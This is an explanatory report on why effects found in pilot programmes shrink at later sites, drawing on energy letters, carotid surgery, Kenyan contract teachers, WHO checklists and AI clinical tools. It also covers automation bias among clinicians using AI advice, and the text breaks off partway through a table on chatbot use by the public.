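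In an even earlier study, researchers hung energy comparisons on the doors of about 300 homes in a wealthy California suburb. The effects were three to six times as large as those at Opower's first ten sites, though hand delivery may account for some of the difference.

### What made the early sites different

Some of the selection was deliberate. Utilities often began with their heaviest users, who had more electricity to save, and extended the programme to other customers if it went well. On average, each new site at the same utility saved 0.09 percentage points less than the one before.

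The differences between utilities seem to have been mostly unintentional. Opower's founders started with personal contacts and talked to 50 to 100 utilities to sign up the first ten. Nobody knew where the letters would work best. But utilities in richer, more environmentalist areas were more eager to join, and their customers responded more strongly to the letters. For-profit utilities mostly waited until early trials had succeeded and states had tightened their conservation rules. Their customers saved less, perhaps because they were less engaged with their utility.

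The utility characteristics that Allcott measured, such as income, ownership and size, explained just under a third of the decline in savings from earlier to later sites. A clinic that compares itself with an AI pilot's sites on a short list of characteristics could likewise miss most of the differences that affect the result.

Opower's letters were also much the same everywhere, and their effect depended little on the utilities' staff. An AI tool that depends on local staff to enter data and check its outputs has more ways to perform differently at a new site.

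In Opower's case, giving up on randomised trials to collect cheaper evidence from a wider range of sites would have been a mistake. A simple before-and-after comparison at the first ten sites put the savings at 2.92% when the true figure was 1.67%, a larger error than either prediction for the later sites. But *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (2021) cites work showing that an unrepresentative trial can mislead more than an observational study.

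### When pilot sites look worse than later ones

Site selection can also make a programme look less effective than it would be elsewhere. An organisation that volunteers to test new ideas may already have adopted several good ones, so a new programme has less left to improve. This may have happened at Penda.

Opower's trials eventually included some selection of this kind. By 2013, for-profit companies made up 74% of its partner utilities but 15% of other utilities, and their customers responded less to the letters. On its own, this would have made the trials understate the national effect. But the partners' customers were still richer and more environmentalist than average, which had a larger effect in the opposite direction. Projecting the average result of all 111 trials to the whole country gave savings of $1.80 billion, but adjusting for the utilities' characteristics reduced the estimate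 to $1.45 billion.

Estimates of harm can also be too high because of which patients are enrolled. Rothwell (2006), in *Factors That Can Affect the External Validity of Randomised Controlled Trials*, notes that early trials of a new treatment often enrol patients with very severe disease, which can exaggerate its risks. But Rothwell finds that careful patient selection, specialist centres and close monitoring usually make trials safer than routine care.

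### Surgery on the carotid artery

Opower's later sites mostly lost some benefit, whereas with carotid endarterectomy the choice of sites affected whether patients lived or died. In this operation, a surgeon clears a narrowed artery in the neck to prevent strokes, but the operation can itself cause a stroke or death. Suppose it prevents 5 strokes per 100 patients over the following years and causes 2 strokes or deaths, so patients benefit on balance. With a surgeon whose operative risk is three times as high, it causes 6 strokes or deaths, and patients would be better off without it.

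Large trials in the 1990s found that carotid endarterectomy, surgery to clear a narrowed neck artery, worked, but only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates could take part. The ACAS trial, which studied patients without symptoms, initially rejected 40% of the surgeons who applied and later barred those whose patients did badly. Rothwell attributes much of the benefit in ACAS to the low operative risk that this selection produced. Across 46 sets of surgical results published in the five years after the trial, operative deaths were eight times as common as in ACAS, and strokes and deaths combined were about three times as common. The eightfold figure is less certain because deaths in the trial were rare.

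Use of the operation nearly doubled after the trials. In seven US states, the increase after ACAS was larger among patients aged 80 or over than among younger patients, although the trials had excluded people older than 80. The share of operations at hospitals with low death rates hardly changed. Wennberg and colleagues (1998), whose study Allcott describes, examined records from a much wider group of hospitals and found significantly higher death rates at those that had not taken part in the trials. Drug treatment might have been the better choice for some patients and hospitals.

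Centres differed in how quickly they treated patients, as well as in surgical skill. In a European trial, patients in Belgium and the Netherlands typically entered the study three weeks after their last symptoms, and patients in the UK more than two months after. The operation has to happen soon after symptoms to prevent most strokes, so its benefit differed greatly between the fast and slow centres. A pilot in Belgium alone would have misled British doctors even if British surgeons were just as good.

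Later evidence about the operation is more mixed. *Surgeon Case Volume and 30-Day Mortality after Carotid Endarterectomy* (Kumamaru, Jalbert and colleagues, 2015) studied patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people. Between 2001 and 2008, patients were more likely to die within 30 days if their surgeon had done fewer than ten of the operations in the past year. But *Procedural Risks of Carotid Intervention in 19,000 Patients* found death rates after the surgery of 0.1% to 0.2%, broadly in line with the trials. The paper suggests that experience, better drugs and better choice of patients may have reduced the risk over time.

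The same data set also covers stenting, in which a doctor props the carotid artery open with a small tube. Ordinary practice had matched the trials for the other carotid treatment, but the gap was much wider for stenting. Among patients with symptoms, 3.3% died in ordinary practice, compared with about 1% across five trials.

One likely reason for such differences is that some procedures depend more on skill than others. *Effectiveness of Transcarotid vs Transfemoral Carotid Stenting for Stroke Prevention* (Columbo, Martinez-Camblor and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of inserting a stent. Results with the older method, through the groin, depended on the operator's experience, but early studies of the newer method, through the neck, found a low stroke risk for beginners and experienced operators alike. Similarly, pilot results for an AI system that needs little expert judgement from its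 users should depend less on the choice of sites.

Medicare also tried to keep later sites similar to the trial sites. For years it paid for stenting only if operators met strict competence standards and hospitals reported their results. It dropped those requirements in October 2023 and left oversight to individual hospitals.

### How trial hospitals differ from others

Allcott also compared US hospitals that had hosted clinical trials with those that had not. Of 4,653 hospitals, 1,722 had hosted a trial of a drug or similar treatment and 1,265 a trial of a procedure such as surgery. The hosts were larger and more urban, and had five or six more of the 21 advanced technologies on a standard list. The table shows the differences in standard deviations between hosts and non-hosts on quality measures.

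| Compared with other hospitals | Hosts of drug trials | Hosts of procedure trials |
|---|---|---|
| Following recommended steps in surgery | 0.35 better | 0.33 better |
| Deaths from heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia | 0.34 better | 0.37 better |
| Communication with patients | 0.36 worse | 0.23 worse |
| Conditions acquired in hospital | 0.13 worse | 0.14 worse |
| Complications in a patient safety index | 0.21 worse | 0.25 worse |

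Trial hospitals had lower death rates, but their patients had more complications and gave lower ratings to communication with doctors and nurses. Allcott suggests that the complications may reflect the patients these hospitals treat rather than the quality of their care. The hospitals may also record complications more thoroughly, which would explain some of the difference.

Even a prestigious pilot site can be weak in ways that matter for a particular AI system. A tool that helps surgeons follow a checklist would probably do better at a trial hospital than elsewhere, but a tool whose safety depends on staff explaining its advice clearly to patients might do better at a smaller hospital.

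### Publication bias as a rival explanation

Results can also shrink after a pilot because only the favourable pilots were published. If ten clinics try a useless tool and only the luckiest publishes its results, the next clinic to try it should expect worse results, even if it is identical to the one that published.

This explanation accounts for much of the evidence on nudges, which are small changes, such as reminders or simpler letters, that encourage people to act. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compares trials published in academic journals with all 126 eligible trials, whatever their results, by two US teams that run nudges for government agencies. On average, nudges raised take-up of the desired behaviour by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and 1.4 points in the government trials. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication,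 made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences in the nudges themselves.

Small trials often cannot distinguish modest effects from chance. In the 2020 draft of their paper, DellaVigna and Linos report that the median nudge trial published in a journal had 484 people in its treatment group and could reliably detect only effects of 6.3 points or more. An estimate from such a trial has to exceed roughly 4.4 points to be statistically significant, so a nudge with a true effect of 1.4 points could reach significance only if chance inflated the estimate. DellaVigna and Linos also estimate that trials with no significant result had about a one in ten chance of publication.

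The draft's data also show no sign that nudges worked better when academics were involved. Government trials without academics had an average effect of 1.7 points, compared with 1.0 for those with direct academic involvement. Expert support therefore does not always inflate a pilot's results, at least for something as simple as a letter.

Publication bias cannot explain the Opower results, however, because Allcott had the results of all 111 trials, published or not, and the trials were large enough to measure small effects. It is also unlikely to explain the carotid results. Surgeons with high death rates have little reason to publish them, so the published figures probably understate the risk outside the trials.

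Evidence from development programmes also suggests that results differ for reasons other than publication bias. Vivalt (2020), in *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, analysed studies of 20 types of programme, such as school meals and deworming. According to Vivalt's 2019 slides, chance accounted for only 9% of the variation in results. In the median case, predictions from other studies about whether a programme would help or harm were right 67% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. In a blog post, Vivalt reported surprisingly little evidence of publication bias, particularly in randomised trials. Development trials are expensive, which may make researchers less willing to leave a disappointing one unpublished.

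AI pilots are probably subject to both publication bias and site selection bias. A vendor has more reason to publicise a successful pilot than a failed one, although the randomised trial at Penda was published despite finding no clear benefit. Publishing the results of every pilot would address publication bias but not site selection bias, because the results would still come from the kinds of sites that join pilots.

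Vivalt also found that programmes run by governments had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, even among studies of similar size. This is a problem if a small study is meant to predict what will happen when a government takes over. One reason may be that governments work in harder places. Their programmes also tend to be much larger, and Vivalt told Giving What We Can, a group that promotes effective charity, that size alone could shrink the effect. For example, a loan that helps one shopkeeper may do so partly at the expense of others, which becomes a bigger problem as more shopkeepers get loans. A change of implementer also changes who trains and supervises the staff, so the gap cannot be attributed to the choice of sites alone.

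## What happens when the pilot's support and management are removed

A new site can receive a programme's full instructions but not the people who trained the pilot's staff, answered their questions and checked their work. Effects often shrink as programmes spread. Implementation scientists, who study how programmes get from research into everyday use, call this "voltage drop", after the loss of voltage along a long cable. The causes vary. Opower's letters stayed much the same as they spread, so the fall in savings came mostly from differences between sites. In other cases the programme itself changes as it spreads.

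Fidelity is how closely a site carries out a programme as its designers intended. Perfect fidelity is rarely the aim, because a site may need to translate the materials or fit the steps around its own shifts. Implementation researchers therefore distinguish a programme's core components, which produce its effect, from its adaptable components, which a site can change without losing the effect. Trials usually test the whole package, so it is often hard to tell which components are core, and a manager may unknowingly cut one to save money.

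### Contract teachers in Kenya

*Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) tested what happens when a government takes over a programme that charities had run successfully. The programme gave schools money to hire an extra teacher on a fixed-term contract. Contract teachers earned far less than civil servants, and schools could replace those who did badly. Earlier trials in western Kenya and India had found that such teachers raised test scores. About 90% of Kenyan primary pupils attend government schools, so only the Ministry of Education could expand the programme nationwide.

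The researchers randomly divided 192 government primary schools across all eight provinces into three groups of 64. The local branch of World Vision, an international non-governmental organisation (NGO), managed the programme in one group, the ministry managed it in another, and the third group got no extra teacher. The programme ran for 17 months from June 2010, with the same contracts and timetable under both managers. Because each school's manager was assigned at random, the comparison avoids the problem with Vivalt's finding, which is that the government programmes may have run in harder places.

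| Effect on maths and English scores, in standard deviations (standard error) | NGO | Government | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.15 (0.11) | 0.12 (0.11) | 0.03 (0.12) |
| Adjusted for schools' earlier scores | 0.18 (0.09) | 0.02 (0.09) | 0.16 (0.10) |
| Each school compared with itself over time | 0.18 (0.09) | −0.02 (0.10) | 0.20 (0.09) |

In the adjusted analyses, the NGO achieved a gain of 0.18 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th to about the 57th percentile, while the government achieved roughly no gain.

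The contrast depends on adjusting for test scores from before the programme began. By chance, the government's schools started with somewhat higher scores, which makes their unadjusted results look better. The researchers checked the randomisation and the test data and found no serious fault in either, so adjusting is reasonable. Even so, the gap is only borderline statistically significant, and the government's true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 0.16 to a gain of 0.20. The trial is fairly good evidence that the government's version did worse, but weaker evidence that it had no effect.

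The usual fidelity checks would have missed the problem, because the required steps were carried out nearly identically in both programmes. About 88% of the government's schools and 86% of the NGO's hired a teacher at some point, and both groups placed teachers in the right grades about equally often. The government's schools had a teacher for slightly less time, 11.6 months compared with 13.0.

Location doesn't seem to have been the problem either. *Scaling Up What Works*, a 2013 working paper on the same trial, compared results across regions and types of school and found nothing about the earlier pilots' locations that cast doubt on their results.

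### Weak administration and political resistance

One possible explanation is that the ministry lacked the capacity to run the programme well. In interviews with 111 of the contract teachers, those under the government reported waiting three months on average for their pay, compared with about two under the NGO. About 85% of the government's teachers worked in schools that had received a monitoring visit, compared with 96% of the NGO's. The government's teachers were also less likely to be in school when observers came (63% compared with 73%), though that difference could be due to chance.

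Only late pay had a reasonably clear link to learning. Each extra month of delay was associated with test-score gains about 0.06 standard deviations smaller. The government's delays were 0.9 months longer, so late pay could account for roughly a third of the gap. This is a correlation, and schools that paid late may have had other problems. Monitoring visits were linked to better scores, but so weakly that chance could explain it.

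The other explanation is political. In October 2010, four months into the trial, the ministry gave in to outside pressure and hired 18,000 contract teachers nationwide without waiting for the results. The teachers' union sued and later went on strike, and in September 2011 the government agreed to give all 18,000 permanent jobs. The deal did not cover the teachers in the trial, but those working for the government might reasonably have expected the same treatment, which would have given them less reason to worry about losing their temporary jobs.

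The interviews support this to some extent. Among government-managed teachers, 38% felt that the union had represented their interests, compared with 15% under the NGO. Pupils of teachers who felt represented gained about 0.2 standard deviations less. Because the two shares differ by only 23 percentage points, this would account for about 0.05 standard deviations, again a little under a third of the gap between the two managers. Bold and colleagues point out that 0.2 is close to the whole gap, but that comparison overstates how much feeling represented mattered.

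Stronger evidence is that the government's programme worked less well where its teachers had contact with the union (by 0.29 standard deviations) or shared a school with one of the 18,000 new recruits (by 0.26). Neither made a noticeable difference under the NGO, a pattern that late pay doesn't readily explain. Bold and colleagues attribute about half the gap to the political backlash. However, contact with the union wasn't randomised, and both results are only weakly significant.

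The evidence for political resistance is therefore somewhat better than the evidence for weak capacity, but neither is firm. J-PAL's *The Effect of a Contract Teacher Program Scale-up on Student Learning*, a summary from a research network that promotes randomised trials, says that both political resistance and weak capacity undermined the government's programme, which is more definite than the data allow. The trial randomised who managed the programme, so it can show that management mattered, but its evidence on why is mostly correlational.

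The trial also varied the contracts, and one version raised scores by 0.53 standard deviations when the government ran it. It combined higher pay, hiring by central officials, and training to help the school's management committee, which includes parents, oversee the teacher. The national programme left out the training, which was slow and expensive. Of the eight versions the government ran in the trial, the one closest to the national programme had the worst result after adjustment for earlier scores, but the second best without that adjustment. Each of these versions ran in only four schools, too few to establish whether the training was a core component.

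### The surgical safety checklist

A checklist for surgeons resembles an AI safety tool more closely, since it is meant to catch mistakes. The World Health Organization published a 19-item list in 2008 to help operating teams communicate and take basic precautions. For *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (2009), Haynes and colleagues introduced the list at eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania, and compared patients before and after. The study covered more than 7,600 patients, according to MDedge's *Reliance on Checklist Cuts Surgical Deaths*.

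The results led to very rapid adoption of checklists. Atul Gawande, the senior author, said in the Harvard Gazette's *Surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications by more than one third* (2009) that there should be "no time wasted" in introducing them, and four countries had already started national programmes. From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly on their use of checklists. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months of surgery before each hospital adopted a checklist with three months after.

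| | Eight-hospital study | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Patients or procedures | More than 7,600 | 215,711 |
| Deaths, before and after | 1.5% and 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65% |
| Complications, before and after | 11.0% and 7.0% | 3.86% and 3.82% |

The fall in deaths in Ontario could have been due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, so Ontario's hospitals may have had some benefit, but far less than the near halving of deaths in the original study.

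A common explanation is that Ontario imposed the checklist without the support that made it work. *International Perspectives on Modifications to the Surgical Safety Checklist* blames "little organized implementation". But 97 of the 101 hospitals told Urbach and colleagues that they had used a special intervention or educational programme. This makes the explanation less certain but doesn't refute it, because some of these efforts may have been no more than a short talk.

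Nearly all large community hospitals later reported using the checklist in 99% or 100% of operations. Lucian Leape, a Harvard researcher who wrote an editorial on the study, was sceptical of these figures, a doubt reflected in the title of The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. A nurse can tick every box even if the team hasn't discussed anything. Public reporting gives hospitals a reason to get the boxes ticked, which can raise measured compliance without improving safety.

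Ontario's patients also had less to gain. About 61% of the procedures were day surgery, and the death rate before the checklist was already half that in the original study. The original estimate of the benefit may also have been too high, since it came from a before-and-after comparison at only eight hospitals. Hospitals' enthusiasm for the checklist seems to have mattered little. Early adopters, which Urbach and colleagues assumed were keener on it, did no better than the rest.

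Programmes with more support have had better results. *International Perspectives* reports a 22% reduction in mortality from a statewide initiative in South Carolina. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a review, reports that the checklist was associated with a 36.6% relative reduction in deaths after surgery in Scotland, where it was part of a national patient safety programme. Patients who did not have surgery showed no such improvement, so better hospital care in general is unlikely to explain the reduction, but other parts of the safety programme could have contributed.

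Urbach and colleagues note that the only later studies that matched the original result also included team training or a broader safety system. This suggests that training is a core part of the checklist. But none of these comparisons assigned the support at random, and hospitals that can sustain a demanding programme are probably already better run.

### The safe childbirth checklist

The WHO's childbirth checklist reminds birth attendants of basic steps such as washing their hands, taking the mother's blood pressure and giving oxytocin to prevent bleeding. The checklist has stronger evidence, including a large randomised trial that measured what happened after coaching ended.

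Spector, Agrawal and colleagues (2012), in *Improving Quality of Care for Maternal and Newborn Health*, piloted the checklist at one hospital in Karnataka, southern India. They watched staff during 499 births before introducing it and 795 after. Staff carried out an average of 10 of 29 essential practices before and 25 after. Stillbirths fell too, but the pilot was too small to show whether the checklist was the reason.

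The pilot had a lot of help. The researchers had chosen the hospital partly for its motivated leaders and adequate supplies, and no staff left during the study. An outside doctor came every two weeks to coach them. Observers collected data on the ward around the clock on most days, with instructions to alert staff if they saw something dangerous. This gave the pilot an extra safety check that an ordinary hospital wouldn't have.

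The BetterBirth trial then tested the checklist at 120 government health facilities in Uttar Pradesh, one of India's poorer states. In *Outcomes of implementing a coaching-based WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist program in India*, Semrau, Hirschhorn and colleagues (2017) matched the facilities in pairs and randomly assigned one of each pair to the programme. Outside nurses coached the staff for eight months, twice a week at first and monthly by the end. The programme provided no medical supplies or clinical training. Independent observers measured practice at 15 of the pairs, and the researchers followed up 157,145 mothers and babies across all 120 facilities.

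| | With the programme | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Essential practices carried out after two months of coaching | 73% | 42% |
| Essential practices carried out four months after coaching ended | 62% | 44% |
| Mother or baby died, or mother seriously ill, within seven days | 15.1% | 15.3% |

The advantage in practices shrank from 31 percentage points to 18, so a little over half of it lasted. Checklist use fell faster, from 57% of admissions during coaching to 17% afterward, which suggests that some habits continued without the checklist. Others faded, such as giving oxytocin promptly, which fell from 80% of mothers to 54%.

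Semrau and colleagues found no difference in deaths or serious illness even during intensive coaching, so the loss of the coaches does not explain the disappointing health results. Coaches also made 42 of the intended 43 visits per facility. The programme changed what staff did but did not measurably improve health.

The care around the checklist may explain this. For example, staff took blood pressure more often but gave no more magnesium sulphate, the drug that prevents seizures in women with dangerously high blood pressure. Semrau and colleagues also mention gaps in skills, supplies and referral care. Molina, Bobanski and colleagues (2022), who include researchers from the trial and the WHO, accept in *The WHO safe childbirth checklist after 5 years* that the checklist alone does not produce safe care.

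Later analyses have looked for benefits that the overall result might have hidden. *Does adherence to evidence-based practices during childbirth prevent perinatal mortality?* examined 3,274 of the observed births and found that each extra practice was associated with 18% lower odds of the baby dying. If the practices caused this difference, the five or six extra practices during coaching should have cut the odds by about two-thirds, but the trial found no such reduction. More likely, staff who carry out more of the practices also give better care in other ways.

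Delaney, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Unpacking the null*, found a large benefit in the facilities with the fewest births. During intensive coaching, 17 babies per 1,000 died in small facilities with the programme, compared with 38 in those without. The analysis was an exploratory search through 30 characteristics and left out patients whom staff had referred elsewhere, so the finding needs confirmation.

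*The World Health Organization Safe Childbirth Checklist on Essential Birth Practices* (Kaplan, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) combined BetterBirth with smaller trials in Indonesia and Pakistan. Use of essential practices rose by 24 percentage points, but there was again no clear difference in deaths overall. In the facilities and months with observers present, the programme was associated with about 10 fewer stillbirths per 1,000 births. The abstract describes this as a result for births where researchers observed the checklist in use, but the observers recorded births whether or not staff used it. The observers' presence may have made the programme work better, although Semrau and colleagues found similar effects at BetterBirth sites with and without observers.

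Kaplan and colleagues also found fewer stillbirths in facilities where stillbirths were already uncommon, but not in those with higher rates. They conclude that places with poor care need more support than a checklist and coaching. If so, a safety tool on its own may help least at the sites with the most harm to prevent.

### Tutoring by phone

Some programmes do remain effective when different staff deliver them. Angrist and colleagues ran randomised trials of phone tutoring in India, Kenya, Nepal, the Philippines and Uganda during COVID-19 school closures (*Building Resilient Education Systems*, 2023). Instructors phoned families regularly and taught children basic arithmetic. The calls raised test scores by 0.30 to 0.35 standard deviations on average, more than the NGO achieved in the contract-teacher trial. In some of the countries, the researchers also randomised whether government teachers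 or NGO instructors made the calls, and the effects were similar.

This is good evidence that programmes don't inevitably fail when governments run them, and it shows that a large effect can recur in very different countries. But the Kenyan and phone trials tested different kinds of handover. In the Kenyan trial, the ministry took over hiring, paying and monitoring the teachers. The phone trials compared who did the teaching, in a study that researchers organised and monitored, so they are weaker evidence of what would happen if a ministry ran the whole programme alone.

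### What survives a change of implementer

Programmes seem to survive better when their effect depends little on the organisation running them. Bold and colleagues mention that Kenya's government successfully ran a national deworming campaign after earlier research trials. Deworming tablets work the same way whoever hands them out. They also suggest that textbooks and school buildings would be easier to scale up than contract teachers, whose motivation depended on whether they believed the contract's terms would hold. The ministry couldn't create that belief by copying the wording of the NGO's contract.

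It also helps if the important part is easy to check. A supervisor can phone a family to ask whether a tutor called, but it is much harder to find out whether a surgical team had a real conversation or whether a birth attendant washes her hands when nobody is watching. If supervisors can see only the paperwork, a site can stop doing the important part of a programme while its records still look perfect.

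Expanding a programme can also create opposition. The 18,000 low-paid teachers threatened other people's wages, which the phone calls and tablets did not. A small pilot may not provoke any resistance, so its results give little warning of how a union or professional body will react once the programme is large enough to matter to it.

These are lessons drawn with hindsight from a handful of programmes. Nobody has shown that they can predict in advance which programmes will survive.

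### Copying software and copying its support

Moving a task from people into code can protect it when a pilot's coaches leave. Penda did this when it replaced the advice button with automatic checks. An automatic alert appears every time, whereas BetterBirth's paper checklist worked only if somebody had a copy and picked it up. An AI tool's code is also the only part of a pilot that a new site can copy exactly, so a thousand clinics can run the same model with the same instructions and alert thresholds.

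But an alert that always appears isn't much use if staff ignore it, as many of Penda's clinicians did in the first month, when results were weaker and active coaching had not yet begun. A clinic that received only a copy of the software would lack much of what Penda built around it.

| At Penda | What another clinic gets by installing the software |
|---|---|
| Alerts with tested thresholds | The same alerts, set for Penda's patients and guidelines |
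| Each clinician's rate of unresolved red alerts | Perhaps the figures, but no manager with time to discuss them |
| Respected colleagues as coaches | Nothing, unless the clinic frees up someone's time |
| Staff who noticed that replies were slow and fixed the problem | The repair, but nobody to find the next fault |

Exact copying can also be a disadvantage. People who run a programme often adjust it to local needs, but software keeps its original settings until someone changes them. The instructions to Penda's model describe Penda's own setting, so a clinic that copied them word for word would be describing a different clinic to the model, which would make the tool less suitable. The developer can also update the underlying model, so the copy may not stay exact. A well-staffed deployer can test the new version before relying on it, but a small one may not know about the update.

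Even a feature that is copied exactly can have a different effect under different management. Clinicians who distrust their managers might see Penda's ranking of them by unresolved red alerts as a disciplinary tool, and might edit their notes to clear the alerts without changing the treatment. This is a guess, but it fits the pattern in Kenya, where identical contracts seem to have meant different things to teachers depending on who managed them.

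AI tools differ most from checklists in what happens when support ends. An unused checklist rarely does harm, but an AI tool keeps giving advice, some of it wrong. Ending support that encourages staff to use the tool may only reduce its benefits, while ending support that teaches them to tell good advice from bad may cause new harm.

Suppose that in every 1,000 consultations, a tool gives clinicians 100 pieces of advice that would each prevent a harm if followed, and 20 that would each cause one.

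| Invented figures per 1,000 consultations | Full support | No encouragement | No training in judging advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good advice followed (harms averted) | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Bad advice followed (harms caused) | 4 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Net harms averted | 56 | 28 | 48 |

Without encouragement, clinicians follow half as much good advice and half as much bad advice as in the pilot, so the tool prevents fewer harms but also causes fewer. Without training in judging advice, they follow bad advice as readily as good, and the tool causes three times as many harms as in the pilot. An evaluator who looked only at harms prevented minus harms caused would prefer the clinic without training, even though the tool harms six times as many patients there as in the clinic without encouragement.

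Pilots that push hard for adoption should be careful about which kind of support they cut first. Encouragement to use the tool tends to last, because vendors and managers want people to use what they have paid for. Fewer people have a reason to support training in when to disagree with the tool, and that training has to be repeated whenever staff leave.

AI pilots could, like BetterBirth, measure results again some months after the coaches leave. They could also record how many hours of coaching and engineering each site received, so that later deployers can see how much support they would have to replace. The follow-up measurement needs to include how often staff follow bad advice from the tool as well as how often they use it, since heavy use after the coaches leave could reflect either good habits or misplaced trust.

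## Whether less expert users catch the AI's errors

Training staff to disagree with an AI tool helps only if they can recognise a bad answer and act on it. Most pilots rely on staff who can do both, but staff at later sites may have less training, a longer queue and nobody to ask.

### What a reviewer has to do

To catch a hazardous output, the user has to read it, recognise the error, have the time and authority to overrule it, and know a better action. An error gets through if any of these steps fails, so small weaknesses compound. Users who succeed at each of the four steps 90% of the time catch 66% of errors, compared with 24% for users who succeed 70% of the time.

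Workload mainly affects whether clinicians read the AI tool's advice. In Agweyu and colleagues' trial at Penda, the median consultation lasted 11 minutes, and in that time clinicians had to take the history, examine the patient, type their notes and read the advice.

*Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making* describes a paradox in which people easily spot nonsense on topics they know well but overlook errors on unfamiliar ones, so they need to know the answer already to avoid being misled. Some outputs are also hard for anyone to check, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that people defer to AI more as its outputs become harder to check.

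Time pressure may affect how bad the resulting errors are more than how often they happen. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged tissue samples with AI help. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), they replaced a correct judgement with the AI's wrong one. The rate was about the same under time pressure, but their estimates were further from the truth.

Even users who are allowed to overrule an AI may be afraid to do so. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes experiments with mock juries in the US. When a radiologist had dismissed a finding that an AI flagged, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient if it was a brain bleed and 78.7% if it was lung cancer. Both figures were higher than when the AI had agreed with the radiologist. Fewer jurors ruled against the doctor if they knew the AI's error rate. A doctor who expects such verdicts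 has a reason to order a scan the patient doesn't need.

A clinician who doubts the AI but has no better plan may follow it anyway. Senior colleagues help most in this situation, but they can also spot errors the clinician missed and support a decision to overrule the tool. Many clinics have no senior colleagues and so lack all of this help. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD, and Agweyu and colleagues note that clinical officers often make complex decisions without anyone senior to consult.

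### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice because a machine gave it. According to *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, it can lead people to follow wrong advice despite evidence against it, or to fail to act because the machine didn't prompt them. At Penda, a clinician would make the first error by accepting a mistaken red alert, and the second by ceasing to worry because of a green tick.

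A randomised trial in Pakistan tested whether doctors would follow incorrect advice from an AI. The 44 doctors in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output. In mid-2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's suggestions. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three cases. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment (95% interval 8 to 20).

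That average covers all six cases. If the planted errors affected only the cases they were in, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. It was probably larger for doctors who read the bad advice, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Every doctor had taken the training, so the trial shows that training wasn't enough to prevent the loss, but it can't show how much the training helped.

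Less experienced users seem to be more vulnerable to the AI's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
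|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, the three groups did almost equally well. A pilot in which the AI makes few errors could therefore show no difference between experts and beginners, even if beginners would miss far more of the errors. The suggestions came from the researchers rather than a real model, so the result doesn't depend on outdated technology. However, 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong, and real tools usually make errors less often than that.

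*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast imaging decisions, also found that doctors with more training were much less likely to be misled by wrong AI estimates (odds ratio 0.09). It included only 20 trainee radiologists, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

Scepticism about AI does not seem to make up for a lack of expertise. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI wrongly classified some fictitious patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most of the doctors gave these patients more doses and judged the drug more effective for them, regardless of how reliable they thought the AI was. A more specific warning may work better, and even a small clinic could give one. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 175 students classified invented tissue samples, and a warning reduced how far they absorbed the AI's mistakes.

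Checking an AI's sources can mislead too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries answered questions alone and then again after seeing an AI's answer and its citations. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of 736 answers, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

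The harmful changes mostly happened when the citations looked convincing. When the doctor was right and the AI was wrong, doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no citation supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did. The numbers are small, and doctors who already found the answer persuasive may have judged its citations more generously. Still, users of a tool that shows its sources have to judge whether those sources support the answer, which is hard for someone who doesn't know the field.

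*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real care, found no systematic difference between the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help and those of doctors who didn't. This is somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that the doctors weren't simply copying the chatbot's assessments. But the notes would also look alike if the chatbot usually reached the same conclusions as they did, so the result is little evidence of whether the doctors would catch a rare error.

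### Members of the public using chatbots

A person using a chatbot at home has no clinician to check the advice. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) studied this situation with 1,298 UK adults in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios written by doctors. They chose a level of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. Three groups each used a different chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's.

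| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
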